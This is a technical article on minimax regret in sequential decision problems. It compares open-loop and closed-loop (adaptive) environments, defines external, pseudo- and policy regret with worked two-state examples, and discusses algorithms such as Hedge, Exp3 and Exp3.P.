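# Open-loop and closed-loop environments in minimax regret analysis of sequential decisions

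## The decision problem and what the environment may know

Minimax regret analysis, a part of decision theory and game theory, studies a learner that must act repeatedly without knowing beforehand what loss each action will bring. In each round, the learner observes the state of a system, picks an action and incurs a loss that depends on both. The action also influences the next state. The environment sets the losses and may change them arbitrarily from one round to the next.

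No learner can guarantee a low total cost, because all the costs might be high. The theory therefore measures regret, which is the learner's total cost minus that of a comparator, usually the best fixed rule chosen with knowledge of all the costs. Minimax regret is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against the worst environment of a given kind.

How low a learner can keep its regret depends on the kind of environment it faces. An open-loop environment fixes all its costs before the first round. A closed-loop environment sets each round's costs in response to what the learner has done so far. Under fairly standard conditions, some learners achieve low regret against open-loop environments. But in some small, well-behaved problems, closed-loop environments can make every learner's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

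### States, policies and mixing

The usual model of the system is a Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, and transition probabilities K(y | x, u), which give the chance that the next state is y when the learner takes action u in state x. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the present state and action affects that chance.

Guan (2015), in *Topics in Online Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a manager who reorders stock. The state is the amount in the store, the action is the size of the order, and the cost combines storage with lost sales. Prices and demand change unpredictably, so the same stock level can be good one week and bad the next. Guan's other example is a patrol car. The state is the intersection where the car stands, the action is the direction it takes, and the cost is the distance to the next crime.

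Older theories each cover only part of this problem. The standard theory of Markov decision processes computes the best behaviour when the costs are known in advance. Reinforcement learning does not require known costs, but it still assumes that average costs stay the same over time. Online learning, which goes back to work by Robbins and Hannan in the 1950s, lets the costs change arbitrarily but has no state, so an action affects only its own round. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour combined states with arbitrarily changing costs in *Online Markov decision processes* (2009), and Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, credit that paper with starting the field.

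The comparator in this theory is normally a stationary policy: a fixed rule P that gives a probability P(u | x) for each action from the current state x alone, with no regard to the date or the past. Once the learner commits to such a rule, the state follows an ordinary Markov chain with transition probabilities

K(y | x, P) = Σ_u K(y | x, u) P(u | x).

If this chain has a unique steady-state distribution π_P, then π_P(x) is the long-run share of rounds that the system spends in state x. If a state is drawn from π_P and the system moves once, the new state also has distribution π_P. Under a cost function f, the policy's long-run average cost per round is the sum of π_P(x) P(u | x) f(x, u) over all states and actions. This reduces a policy and a cost function to a single number, which simplifies proofs.

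The real system does not begin in its steady state, of course. Mixing is the rate at which the influence of the starting point fades. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2018), in *Relax but stay in control*, assume a strong form of it. Take two different probability distributions μ1 and μ2 for the present state and let both evolve for one round under the same policy P. There must be a constant τ, the same for every policy, such that

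‖μ1 K_P − μ2 K_P‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ) ‖μ1 − μ2‖.

Here μK_P is the distribution one round later, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. With τ = 10, each round removes about a tenth of the difference, and fifty rounds leave less than one per cent of it.

*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) makes a weaker assumption. It requires a constant γ such that, after t rounds under any stationary policy, the distance to the steady state is at most 2e^(1−t/γ). This distance is never more than 2, so the bound has no effect for the first γ rounds.

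Both conditions are restrictive. Guan and colleagues point out that under theirs, whatever the policy, any two states must share some state that the system can reach from both in one step. The patrol car fails this on any map bigger than a few blocks. It also fails the weaker condition if the driving is reliable, because one stationary policy is to circle the same block forever, and then the car's position in round 1,000 still depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues give a two-state example in which the system switches states every round with certainty. With their rewards restated as costs, the second state has cost 1 in even rounds, the first state has cost 1 in odd rounds, and all other costs are 0. The learner then incurs a cost of 1 in every round or in none, depending only on the starting state.

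### One round, in order

Guan and colleagues write the interaction as a game that repeats for T rounds. Round t goes like this:

1. The learner observes the current state X_t.
2. The learner settles on a probability for each action and draws its action U_t accordingly.
3. At the same time the environment selects a cost function f_t, and it announces f_t once the learner has acted.
4. The learner pays f_t(X_t, U_t).
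5. The system moves to a new state X_{t+1}, drawn from the transition probabilities K(· | X_t, U_t).

Here, the cost function assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. Some of the literature, including Yu and colleagues, uses rewards instead, and one minus the reward serves as the cost. Each round's cost function is announced after the learner acts, so the learner's strategy can depend on all earlier cost functions and on all states up to and including the current one, but not on the current cost function.

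In step 2, the learner draws its action at random because an environment that reacts to past choices can predict a deterministic learner's next action and assign it a high loss. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers only randomised learners because a deterministic one cannot achieve sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) against such an environment.

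In step 3 the learner sees the whole function f_t, including the costs it would have incurred in other states and with other actions. This is called full information. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the cost it incurred. Yu and colleagues treat both cases, while Guan and colleagues treat only full information.

The environment plays no part in step 5. It sets the costs, and only the learner's actions affect the state. The environment also need not have a goal. Guan and colleagues call their game "one-sided" because they leave the opponent's aims unspecified, so the environment may represent many other people, the weather, or a real enemy.

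Much recent work uses a slightly different protocol, in which play is divided into many short episodes that all start from the same fixed state. Schlisselberg and colleagues use this protocol and also let the environment change the transition probabilities at a few steps of every episode. The best achievable regret then grows exponentially in the number of such steps, and it can grow exponentially in the length of the episode if the environment can change the probabilities at every step. Most of the literature therefore keeps the transitions fixed, as the five steps above do.

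### What the environment sees before it chooses

The protocol does not specify what information is used to choose f_t, and most of what follows depends on this. Saying that an environment "sees" something means only that f_t may depend on it. The possibilities can be ordered from least to most information.

| Environment | What f_t may depend on | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Nothing that happens during play | Yu and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, for their positive results |
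| Past-only (closed-loop) | States and actions up to round t−1 | Yu and colleagues, for an opponent in general |
| Current-state (closed-loop) | The same, plus the state X_t | Guan and colleagues, for an adaptive environment |
| Current-action | The same, plus the action U_t | Neither |

In the minimax calculation, the learner commits to a strategy and the worst sequence of cost functions is then chosen, so an open-loop environment may exploit every weakness of that strategy. The sequence cannot depend on the actions the learner happens to draw or the states the system happens to reach. The costs may themselves be random, as Yu and colleagues remark, provided that they are independent of the states and actions. This assumption is often reasonable, since one small buyer hardly moves a market price and one driver hardly changes the traffic.

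A past-only environment may use the complete record up to the previous round. In the protocol of Yu and colleagues, the opponent picks its function before the current state is revealed. The closed-loop environment of Guan and colleagues may also use the current state, so its choice in round t may depend on the states up to and including X_t and the actions up to U_{t−1}. It may also randomise.

The two environments differ only in whether they observe the outcome of the latest random transition. A past-only environment that knows the transition probabilities can compute the probability of each possible current state, but it does not know which one occurred. The two environments coincide when transitions are deterministic and differ greatly when transitions are very noisy.

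The difference between an environment that sees only the past and one that also sees the current state is easy to miss, because Guan and colleagues introduce their closed-loop environment right after recalling a counterexample by Yu and colleagues. In that counterexample, the opponent uses only the past and still forces regret proportional to T. The same lower bound applies to the closed-loop environment, which can always ignore the current state. A lower bound proved for current-state environments, however, needs a separate argument before it applies to past-only ones. In general, giving the environment more information can raise the worst-case regret but never lower it.

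An environment that also sees the current action is too strong to be interesting. In every round, it could assign a loss of 1 to the action the learner has just taken and 0 to all the others. The word "simultaneously" in the protocol of Guan and colleagues rules this out.

Some environments do not fit on the ladder. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary responds to the learner's most recent policies, including the one for the current episode. It knows the rule the learner will use to draw its actions but does not react to the actions drawn.

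### Where the names come from

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer is under open-loop control because it runs for its set hours however warm the house gets. Adding a thermostat makes the control closed-loop, because the measured temperature then affects when the boiler runs.

The theory of dynamic games, in which several players steer a common state over time, borrowed the terms to describe what a player knows. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) gives the formal definitions. A player with open-loop information knows only the initial state, one with closed-loop information knows every state up to and including the current one, and one with "feedback" information knows only the current state. More recent papers, such as *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) and *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic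 Games* (2026), treat open-loop and feedback as the two extremes. Guan and colleagues take their game terms from Başar and Olsder's standard textbook on dynamic games, which probably explains why their closed-loop environment sees the current state. In regret analysis, the label normally describes only the environment. The learner observes the state throughout, so its strategy is closed-loop in either case.

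Learning theory usually calls the environment an "adversary" and describes it as "oblivious" or "adaptive". *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) defines an adversary as oblivious if it chooses the entire sequence of functions before the game starts. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* calls an adversary adaptive if its loss function may depend on the learner's previous choices. Two terms are enough because these problems have no state, so the past-only and current-state environments are the same. It can be unclear which of the two an author means only when the problem has states.

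Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, complain that the usual description of the game hides what the adversary knows. They propose an equivalent one in which every adversary, adaptive or not, chooses all its cost functions before play begins. The cost function for round t, f_t, takes the learner's whole sequence of actions x_1, …, x_t as input. The adversary is oblivious if f_t depends only on the current action x_t, and without that restriction it is adaptive. Including x_t as an input gives the adversary no advance look at the current action, because x_t is only the point at which the cost function is evaluated. A closed-loop environment can therefore fix its complete plan in advance, as an open-loop one does. Its plan specifies responses to the learner's past actions, however, so the resulting costs depend on what the learner has done.

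### A two-state example

A system with two states, A and B, is enough to show how the environments differ. It starts in A, and both the learner and the environment know this. In every round, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to the other with probability 0.1, whatever the learner does. The costs depend only on the state, so the environment's choice in round t is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, f_t(A) and f_t(B).

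This decision problem is degenerate because no action affects the system's trajectory, and in any given round all actions incur the same loss. Once regret is defined exactly, it differs between open-loop and closed-loop environments even in this problem, but the difference cannot come from the learner's skill.

The environments differ only in what they know about the state. An open-loop environment knows only the starting state and the probability of 0.9, and must choose all its pairs of numbers in advance from these. A past-only environment also knows the previous round's state, so it can guess the current state well but not with certainty. A current-state environment knows the current state. Seeing the current action as well would add nothing in this example, because the action affects neither the cost nor the next state.

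## Defining minimax regret for environments that commit and environments that respond

The open-loop definition comes from Guan and colleagues. Write η(P, f) for the long-run average cost per round of a stationary policy P under a cost function f. The comparator is the policy with the lowest total over the T cost functions, and its total is

Ψ(f_1, …, f_T) = min_P Σ_t η(P, f_t).

Here P ranges over the stationary policies that have a unique steady-state distribution. The minimax regret against an open-loop environment is then

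V_open = inf_γ sup_(f_1, …, f_T) { E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t)] − Ψ(f_1, …, f_T) }.

For practical purposes inf and sup mean minimum and maximum. The symbol γ stands for the learner's strategy.

The supremum is outside the expectation E, which averages over the learner's draws and the system's random moves, so the environment's choice can depend on every probability in γ but not on the outcome of any draw. If the supremum were inside E, the environment could choose after all the draws and put a cost of 1 on exactly the state-action pairs that occurred.

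Guan and colleagues count regret as a total over T rounds, so a learner does well if V_open grows more slowly than T. Yu and colleagues divide regret by T and require this average to go to zero. They treat regret as a random quantity that varies between runs, and require the convergence to hold with probability 1, not only in expectation.

The comparator has to be a fixed policy, or at least one that rarely changes. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and a fair coin decides in each round which action has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Any learner has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds. A comparator chosen with knowledge of all the coin flips and free to switch actions every round would have zero loss, so any learner's expected regret against it would be T/2.

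### Replacing the sequence by a rule

A closed-loop environment commits to a response rule δ = (δ_1, …, δ_T) instead of a sequence. Each δ_t maps what the environment has observed by round t to a probability distribution over cost functions.

Guan and colleagues write the regret against such a rule by keeping the old formula and moving the comparator's term under the expectation. With the infimum and supremum in front, the minimax regret becomes

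V_closed = inf_γ sup_δ E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t) − Ψ(f_1, …, f_T)].

Since every fixed sequence is also a response rule, V_closed is at least as large as V_open.

The move looks harmless, but it changes what the comparator is. The cost functions now depend on which states and actions happened to come up, so two runs of the same learner against the same rule can end with different cost functions and different best policies. "The best policy in hindsight" might therefore mean the best policy for this particular run, or the policy that does best on average over the runs the learner could have had. It might also mean the policy that would have done best if it had been the one playing. Each reading gives its own regret:

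R_in = E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t) − min_P Σ_t η(P, f_t)]

R_out = E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t)] − min_P E[Σ_t η(P, f_t)]

R_pol = E^(γ,δ)[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t)] − min_P E^(P,δ)[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t)]

R_in and R_out are both forms of external regret, because both evaluate the comparator on the cost functions that the learner's own play brought about. R_in compares the learner with the best policy for each run, chosen inside the expectation. R_out, usually called pseudo-regret, compares the learner with a single policy chosen outside the expectation. R_pol is policy regret, and its superscripts show that the learner plays against the rule δ in one term and the comparator does in the other.

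R_out never exceeds R_in, because the best comparator chosen separately for each run has an expected loss no greater than that of the best comparator fixed across runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note this inequality for the same pair of definitions in problems without states, in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

Papers differ on which version of external regret is standard. Arora and colleagues, in the 2012 paper that introduced the term "policy regret", call the outside version the most common measure, while Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, call the inside version the more common one. Both papers cite the same 2002 article by Auer and colleagues as an example, and Dekel is an author of both.

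### Why the definitions agree for a fixed sequence

Against a fixed sequence, R_in equals R_out:

- For each P, the total Σ_t η(P, f_t) is the same number in every run.
- Averaging a constant changes nothing, so the minimum can stand on either side of the expectation.

R_out also equals R_pol, apart from a small correction for the starting state:

- A rule that ignores its inputs produces the same f_1, …, f_T whoever is playing.
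- The comparator therefore pays for the same cost functions in both formulas.

The correction arises because the comparator starts in the real initial state in R_pol but in its steady state in η(P, f). If the system mixes, the difference stays below a constant independent of T.

The argument for R_in and R_out requires a fixed sequence, and a random sequence is not enough even if it is independent of the learner. Suppose two actions have costs set by separate fair coin flips in each of 10,000 rounds. Every learner and each action has an expected total cost of 5,000, so R_out is 0. But the smaller of the two actions' totals in each run averages about 4,972, so R_in is about 28 for every learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the same effect in bandit problems with random rewards, where some learners achieve pseudo-regret of order log T but expected regret cannot in general be better than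 order √T.

This does not change the minimax value. A randomising open-loop environment draws one fixed sequence from many, so its average R_in cannot exceed the regret on the worst of them. A bound that holds for every fixed sequence therefore also holds for random ones, under either definition.

### How far apart they can be

Once the environment responds, the three numbers can differ greatly. One example is a problem with one state and two actions, where all costs in round 1 are 0. Under the loyalty rule, the action the learner chose in round 1 costs 0 from round 2 on, and the other action costs 1. Under the novelty rule, these costs are swapped. The learner flips a fair coin to choose its action in each of 100 rounds, and the comparison policies are the two that always play one action.

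| | Loyalty rule | Novelty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's expected cost | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| R_in | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| R_out | 0 | 0 |
| R_pol | 49.5 | −49.5 |

In every run, one action has no loss from round 2 on, so the best action for that run has a total loss of 0 and R_in is 49.5. Before the first coin flip, however, each action is equally likely to be the one with no loss, so each has an average total loss of 49.5 and R_out is 0.

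External regret is the same under both rules although they reward opposite behaviour, and only policy regret differs between them. Under the loyalty rule, a constant player would have lost nothing, and the learner lost 49.5 by flipping coins. Under the novelty rule, a constant player would have lost 99, and flipping coins halved that loss.

Under the novelty rule, the learner's policy regret rises from −49.5 to 0 if the comparators include a policy that, like the learner, flips a fair coin in every round. Under external regret, a coin-flipping comparator can never beat both constant ones, because its expected loss is the average of theirs. This no longer holds when the environment responds to the comparator, so policy regret can depend on whether the comparators include randomised policies, even in a problem with no states.

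Arora and colleagues describe external regret against an environment that responds as the loss in a peculiar situation where the adversary reacts to the player's original actions, but the player "somehow manages to secretly play" a different sequence. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) goes further and argues that external regret has no natural interpretation in this case, because the benchmark itself depends on what the player did. *Online Learning in Reactive Environments*, a talk abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, raises the same objection for settings such as financial markets, health care and social networks.

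Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also call the interpretation ambiguous, but they defend studying external regret because it uses the same hypothetical as the definition of an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating while the opponents' behaviour stays fixed. This seems a fair defence for someone who wants to know where repeated play will settle. It is much less useful to a learner choosing a policy, because the opponents would respond to an actual change of policy.

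The choice between R_in and R_out also matters in games. When two learning algorithms play each other, each is a closed-loop environment for the other. *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) shows that bounds on pseudo-regret then do not guarantee that the pair will approach a solution of a zero-sum game, because adding up the two players' regrets requires R_in.

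Mixing up the definitions can also make true results look contradictory. An extension of Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, has external regret of at most order √T against adaptive adversaries. Yet an adaptive adversary can force any algorithm's policy regret to grow in proportion to T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that readers easily misunderstand external regret bounds against adaptive adversaries, and they attribute the apparent conflict to the two definitions of regret.

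### Two things called policy regret

In a problem with states, a comparator can visit different states than the learner, and the environment can also respond to it differently. The term "regret" can therefore refer to two different measures.

*Online learning with dynamics* (Bhatia and Sridharan, 2020) modifies the classical notion of regret, which evaluates the comparator in the states that the learner visited. That notion makes no sense for a patrol car. A policy that keeps the car near the busy part of town would get no credit for being there, because the calculation would put the car wherever the learner had driven in each round. The paper instead evaluates the comparator in the states it would have reached by following its own policy from the start, but keeps the environment's moves the same as they were against the learner.

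Arora and colleagues recompute the environment's responses for the comparator's actions. Their problem has no states. The comparator is a sequence of actions y_1, …, y_T with total loss Σ_t f_t(y_1, …, y_t), where each f_t depends on the whole history of play. Extending this definition to a problem with states gives R_pol, which evaluates the comparator on the trajectory it would produce and the responses it would receive.

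| Comparator's states | Comparator's cost functions | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's | The learner's | Classical regret, in Bhatia and Sridharan's account |
| Its own | The learner's | External regret here; "policy regret" for Bhatia and Sridharan |
| Its own | Its own | Policy regret for Arora and colleagues, and here |

Bhatia and Sridharan place the minimum over policies outside the expectation, so their measure is a form of R_out. They remark that the version with the minimum inside is hard to handle in general, because long-run averages over a randomly changing state need not converge uniformly across policies.

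The two senses are closer than the table suggests when the environment's response depends only on the learner's last m moves. Bhatia and Sridharan show how to treat such a problem as one with states, where the state is the list of those m moves. Re-running the state then re-runs the environment's memory as well, so the two measures agree. Only the function that turns the list into a cost stays fixed, and the environment had settled that function in advance. For an environment with limited memory, then, the distinction depends on whether the modeler counts the environment's reactions as part of the state.

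Without such a rewriting, the distinction matters, and overlooking it makes Bhatia and Sridharan's results easy to misread. They prove that minimax regret in online Markov decision processes is of order √T and say that this covers an adaptive adversary, whereas Yu and colleagues give an example in which an opponent that reacts to the learner forces regret proportional to T. The two results are consistent because Bhatia and Sridharan's minimax value takes the average over random transitions last, after all the environment's moves. Their adversary can therefore respond to the policies the learner has picked, but not to the states the system has actually reached.

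*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* uses another variant, in which the adversary responds to the learner's last m policies, one per episode. The definition evaluates a fixed comparator policy as if the adversary's response to it were settled from the first episode. It therefore ignores the adversary's initial transient, just as the steady-state comparator ignores the system's. This simplification affects at most the first m − 1 episodes.

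*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies the distinction to choosing a hyperparameter, a setting chosen for training a model. External regret compares the search with the single setting that would have done best on the training accuracies "witnessed" during the search. Policy regret compares it with how well a setting would have done if the search had used it from the beginning. The two can differ if the options improve with use.

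### Three comparators for one policy

Even with the environment's moves held fixed, there is more than one way to work out what a stationary policy would have paid. Yu and colleagues define three, here restated as costs:

1. Same start: the comparator begins in the learner's initial state, moves at random under its own policy, and pays f_t in round t. Yu and colleagues call the resulting measure worst-case regret, though it involves no maximum over environments.
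2. Steady state: the comparator pays η(P, f_t) in round t, as if it had been running forever. Guan and colleagues use this one.
3. Averaged costs: the comparator begins in the learner's initial state but pays the average of all T cost functions in every round. This fits a comparator that knows how often each cost function occurs but not when.

Yu and colleagues show that if the environment is open-loop and the system satisfies their mixing condition, total regret under the same-start or averaged-cost comparator differs from that under the steady-state comparator by at most 2eγ, where e is about 2.718 and γ is their mixing constant. The choice among these comparators is therefore a matter of convenience when analyzing a learning algorithm, and Yu and colleagues do most of their analysis in the steady state.

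Without mixing, regret depends heavily on whether the comparator is evaluated in steady state or from the learner's starting state. In one example, the system switches states every round, and the learner's total loss over T rounds is either T or 0. The steady-state comparator has a loss of 1/2 per round, so regret is either T/2 or −T/2. A comparator with the same start always has the same loss as the learner, so regret is 0.

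### The two-state example, computed

Suppose a system with states A and B starts in A and runs for T = 100 rounds. In each round it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, whatever the learner does. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, so the steady-state comparator incurs a loss of (f_t(A) + f_t(B))/2 in round t. All policies are equivalent here, so R_in and R_out are equal and every learner is minimax.

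The open-loop environment knows only that the system starts in A. The probability of still finding it there is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1) in round t, since each round shrinks the excess over one half by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The expected regret in round t is

0.5 × 0.8^(t−1) × (f_t(A) − f_t(B)).

The worst choice is to give A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0 in every round. The total regret is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which is about 2.5, even if T is a million.

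The past-only environment puts the cost of 1 on the state that the system occupied in the previous round. The system is still there with probability 0.9, so the learner's expected cost is 0.9 and the comparator's is 0.5. In round 1 the environment knows the state, so the learner's cost is 1 and the difference is 0.5. The total regret is 0.5 + 0.4 × 99 = 40.1.

The current-state environment assigns the cost of 1 to the system's current state. The learner incurs 1 in every round, the comparator again incurs 0.5, and the total regret is 50.

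So regret is bounded against the open-loop environment and proportional to T against the other two, even though no learner can do anything wrong in this problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark that, without states, the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only for a randomised player, because the adversary can simulate a deterministic one in advance. With states, the distinction can matter for a deterministic player too. The responding environments here would gain just as much against a deterministic learner, because the randomness they exploit is in the system.

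Policy regret is 0 in all three cases, because any other policy would lead to the same state transition probabilities, the same responses from the environment and the same expected total cost. Against the environments described, the learner's expected total cost is 52.5, 90.1 and 100 respectively.

Yu and colleagues' other comparators give slightly different figures. Each entry below assumes the environment that is worst for the comparator in that row.

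| Comparator | Open-loop | Past-only | Current-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state | 2.5 | 40.1 | 50 |
| Same start | 0 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Averaged costs | 4.1 | 39.95 | 49.9 |
| Environment responds to the comparator (policy regret) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixing constant in this example is about 4.5, so Yu and colleagues' bound allows the first three rows to differ from the steady-state figures by about 24. The actual differences are below 3. The lemma does not cover environments that respond, but the differences are just as small for them, because the effect of a comparator's starting state fades at the same rate whatever the costs are.

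The same-start row also shows that Bhatia and Sridharan's version of policy regret depends on what the environment can see. Their comparator has the same start as the learner and faces the environment's original moves. In their game, the environment cannot see the random states, so it belongs in the open-loop column and regret is 0. If it could see the states and their formula were kept, with fresh random transitions for the comparator, the "policy regret" of a learner with no influence on anything would be 38.5 or 48.6.

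## Cases where an environment gains nothing by responding

An environment gains from responding only if it learns something during play that it could not have worked out beforehand and can use it to raise the learner's regret. If nothing in the game is random, the environment learns nothing new. If the problem has no state and the learner sees whole cost functions, the environment learns the learner's past random draws, but the learner can choose its next move in a way that does not depend on them. In both cases, the minimax external regret is the same for open-loop and closed-loop environments.

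### When nothing is random

Suppose the learner is deterministic, each action in each state leads to one certain next state, and the environment uses any response rule δ that does not randomise. From the starting state X_1, the environment can compute the rule's first cost function f_1, the learner's first action U_1 and the next state X_2. From these it can compute f_2, U_2 and X_3, and so on to round T. It can therefore fix the list f_1, …, f_T in advance and play it as an open-loop environment would. The learner sees the same costs in the same states, so it takes the same actions and incurs the same total cost. The comparator's total cost Ψ depends only on the list, so the regret is also the same.

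A randomised response rule is no stronger than a deterministic one, because the learner's average regret cannot exceed its regret under the worst of the rule's random choices. So against a deterministic learner, the worst response rule causes exactly as much regret as the worst fixed sequence.

Both the learner and the transitions have to be deterministic. In the two-state example, where no action mattered and only the state moved at random, regret was 2.5 against the open-loop environment and 40.1 against the past-only one.

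The common value in this equality is large. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives the standard example, which has two actions, no state and a deterministic learner. In each round, the environment predicts the learner's action and assigns it a loss of 1, and assigns the other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the learner's total loss is T. The two actions' total losses add up to T, so the better action has a total loss of at most T/2, and regret is at least T/2. Even an open-loop environment can do this, because it can compute all of a deterministic learner's actions in advance.

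The equality holds for external regret only, because the list f_1, …, f_T does not record how δ would have responded to the comparator.

### When the learner sees every cost

Now the learner can randomise, but there is no state. In round t it chooses one of N actions, picking action i with probability p_t(i). The cost of action i is f_t(i), and the learner sees all of f_t after acting.

A standard learner is exponential weights, also called Hedge. It sets p_t(i) proportional to exp(−η × the total cost of action i so far), where η is a positive constant. Its expected cost in round t, just before it draws an action, is p_t·f_t, the sum of p_t(i) f_t(i) over the actions. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the total of p_t·f_t exceeds the total cost of the best action by at most B = √((T ln N)/2), whatever the sequence of cost functions. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, B is about 59.

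That bound holds for every fixed sequence. It carries over to a responding environment like this:

1. Take one run of the game. It ends with some particular sequence f_1, …, f_T.
2. Each p_t depends only on the earlier cost functions in that sequence. The learner's probabilities are therefore the ones it would have used if an open-loop environment had fixed the same sequence beforehand.
3. So the bound B holds for this run, and for every other run.
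4. The environment chose f_t before the learner drew U_t. Given everything up to then, the learner's expected cost in round t is p_t·f_t.
5. Averaging over runs, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the average of the best action's total in each run by at most B.

The last step bounds R_in and therefore R_out, which is never larger. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also bound the learner's actual loss, not just its average. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small number, not a response rule), luck in the draws adds at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). In the example with 10,000 rounds, regret therefore stays below about 211 with 99 per cent probability against any environment that does not see the current draw.

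The book's proof is different and has a weak point. It replaces each round's term with that round's own worst case, adds these up, and equates the sum with the worst case over whole sequences. Suppose there are two actions and all costs are 0. Exponential weights then stay at one half each, and the worst possible regret in any single round is 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds these single-round worst cases add up to 5,000, but no whole sequence produces a regret above 59. The equation is correct if the worst cases are nested, meaning that each round's worst case is chosen given the choices in earlier rounds. The result still holds because the five steps above do not use the equation.

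So far this shows only that a learner that ignores its own past draws keeps its guarantee. The two minimax values are equal because any learner can be replaced by one of this kind with the same regret against every fixed sequence. For each sequence of earlier cost functions, the second learner computes the overall probability that the original takes action i in round t, averaging over the original's past draws. It uses these averages as its p_t and draws afresh every round. Against any fixed sequence, the two learners have the same expected cost in every round, so they have the same regret. The five steps apply to the second learner because it ignores its own past draws, so a responding environment gains nothing.

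Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, prove a more general version, in which the environment has an optimal strategy that ignores the learner's moves and the learner has an optimal strategy that ignores its own moves. They call the claim about the learner folklore and say they had not seen a proof of it. Their version also covers restricted environments, such as those whose choices have random noise added. They stress that the result depends on measuring external regret.

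### Fresh randomness

An environment can gain by responding if the learner does not draw its action afresh in each round. With two actions and 100 rounds, suppose one learner flips a fair coin in every round to choose its action, while a second flips it once and repeats that action to the end. Both have the same expected loss against any fixed sequence of losses, and the worst sequence gives each an expected regret of 50. A responding environment still cannot raise the first learner's expected regret above 50. But the second learner's actions are predictable after round 1, so the environment can assign a loss of 1 to the repeated action and 0 to the other. The second learner's regret against the best action of each run then averages 99.

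Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Hannan introduced, adds a little random noise to each action's total loss so far and picks the action with the lowest result. Drawing the noise once and keeping it makes the analysis easier, but the learner's past actions then give information about its future ones. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) therefore first proves the bound for a single noise vector and a fixed loss sequence. It then notes that drawing new noise every round gives the same expected regret against that sequence, and only after that considers a responding environment.

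*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) needs a similar fix. Its learner can ask for help in some rounds, and it relies on an earlier result for oblivious adversaries, in which the learner makes a set number of queries at random times. To cover adaptive adversaries, the learner instead decides whether to ask in each round independently, with a fixed probability. If the number of queries were set, an adaptive environment's later choices could depend on whether any queries remained, which could be determined from past queries.

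### When the environment sees the current action

Step 4 of the argument requires the environment to choose f_t before the learner draws its action. If the environment sees the draw first, the strategy it used against a deterministic learner in the two-action example also works against a randomising one, and forces regret of at least T/2 in every run.

The bound in step 3 still holds. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights keep the total of p_t·f_t within 59 of the best action's total, so it is at most 5,059. But because the loss function now depends on the draw, that total is no longer the learner's expected loss, which is 10,000.

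Adding a state also defeats the argument, as Yu and colleagues show, even for an environment that sees only the past.

### When the learner sees only its own cost

Under bandit feedback, the learner's later probabilities have to depend on its own draws, because the draws determine which costs it observes. This undermines step 2, because the same sequence of cost functions can lead to many different sequences of probabilities, depending on which actions the learner tried. A bound for each fixed sequence of cost functions is now a bound on an average over the draws, while a responding environment can choose later costs to suit the actual draws.

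How much of the result still holds depends on which external regret is meant. Exp3 fills in the missing costs by estimating the cost of each action i as f_t(i)/p_t(i) if the learner played i, and 0 otherwise. These estimates are correct on average because f_t does not depend on the current draw. Exp3 then runs exponential weights on the estimates, which it knows in full, so the run-by-run argument applies to them. For any single action fixed in advance, the estimated and real costs are equal in expectation, which gives a bound of order √(T N ln N) on the pseudo-regret R_out, even if the environment responds.

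This does not give a bound on R_in. The best action of a run is known only after the run ends, and it may depend on the learner's random draws. A responding environment can therefore tend to make the lowest-cost action one whose cost the learner has overestimated. These errors can be large, since an action played with probability 0.01 gets an estimate of either 0 or 100 times its true cost.

Auer and Chiang (2016) give the same warning about pseudo-regret bounds against adaptive adversaries in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. Slivkins (2019) adds in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that some positive results do carry over from pseudo-regret to regret.

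Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, closes the gap by keeping every action's probability above a floor and biasing its estimates in favour of actions it has rarely played. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against an adaptive adversary is of order √(T N log(N/δ)). Setting δ = 1/T turns this into a bound on R_in, because the runs where the bound fails have total probability at most 1/T and regret at most T, so they add at most 1 to the average. Fixed sequences already force any bandit learner into regret of order √(T N), so the environment gains at most a logarithmic factor by responding.

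### Gaps found since 2024

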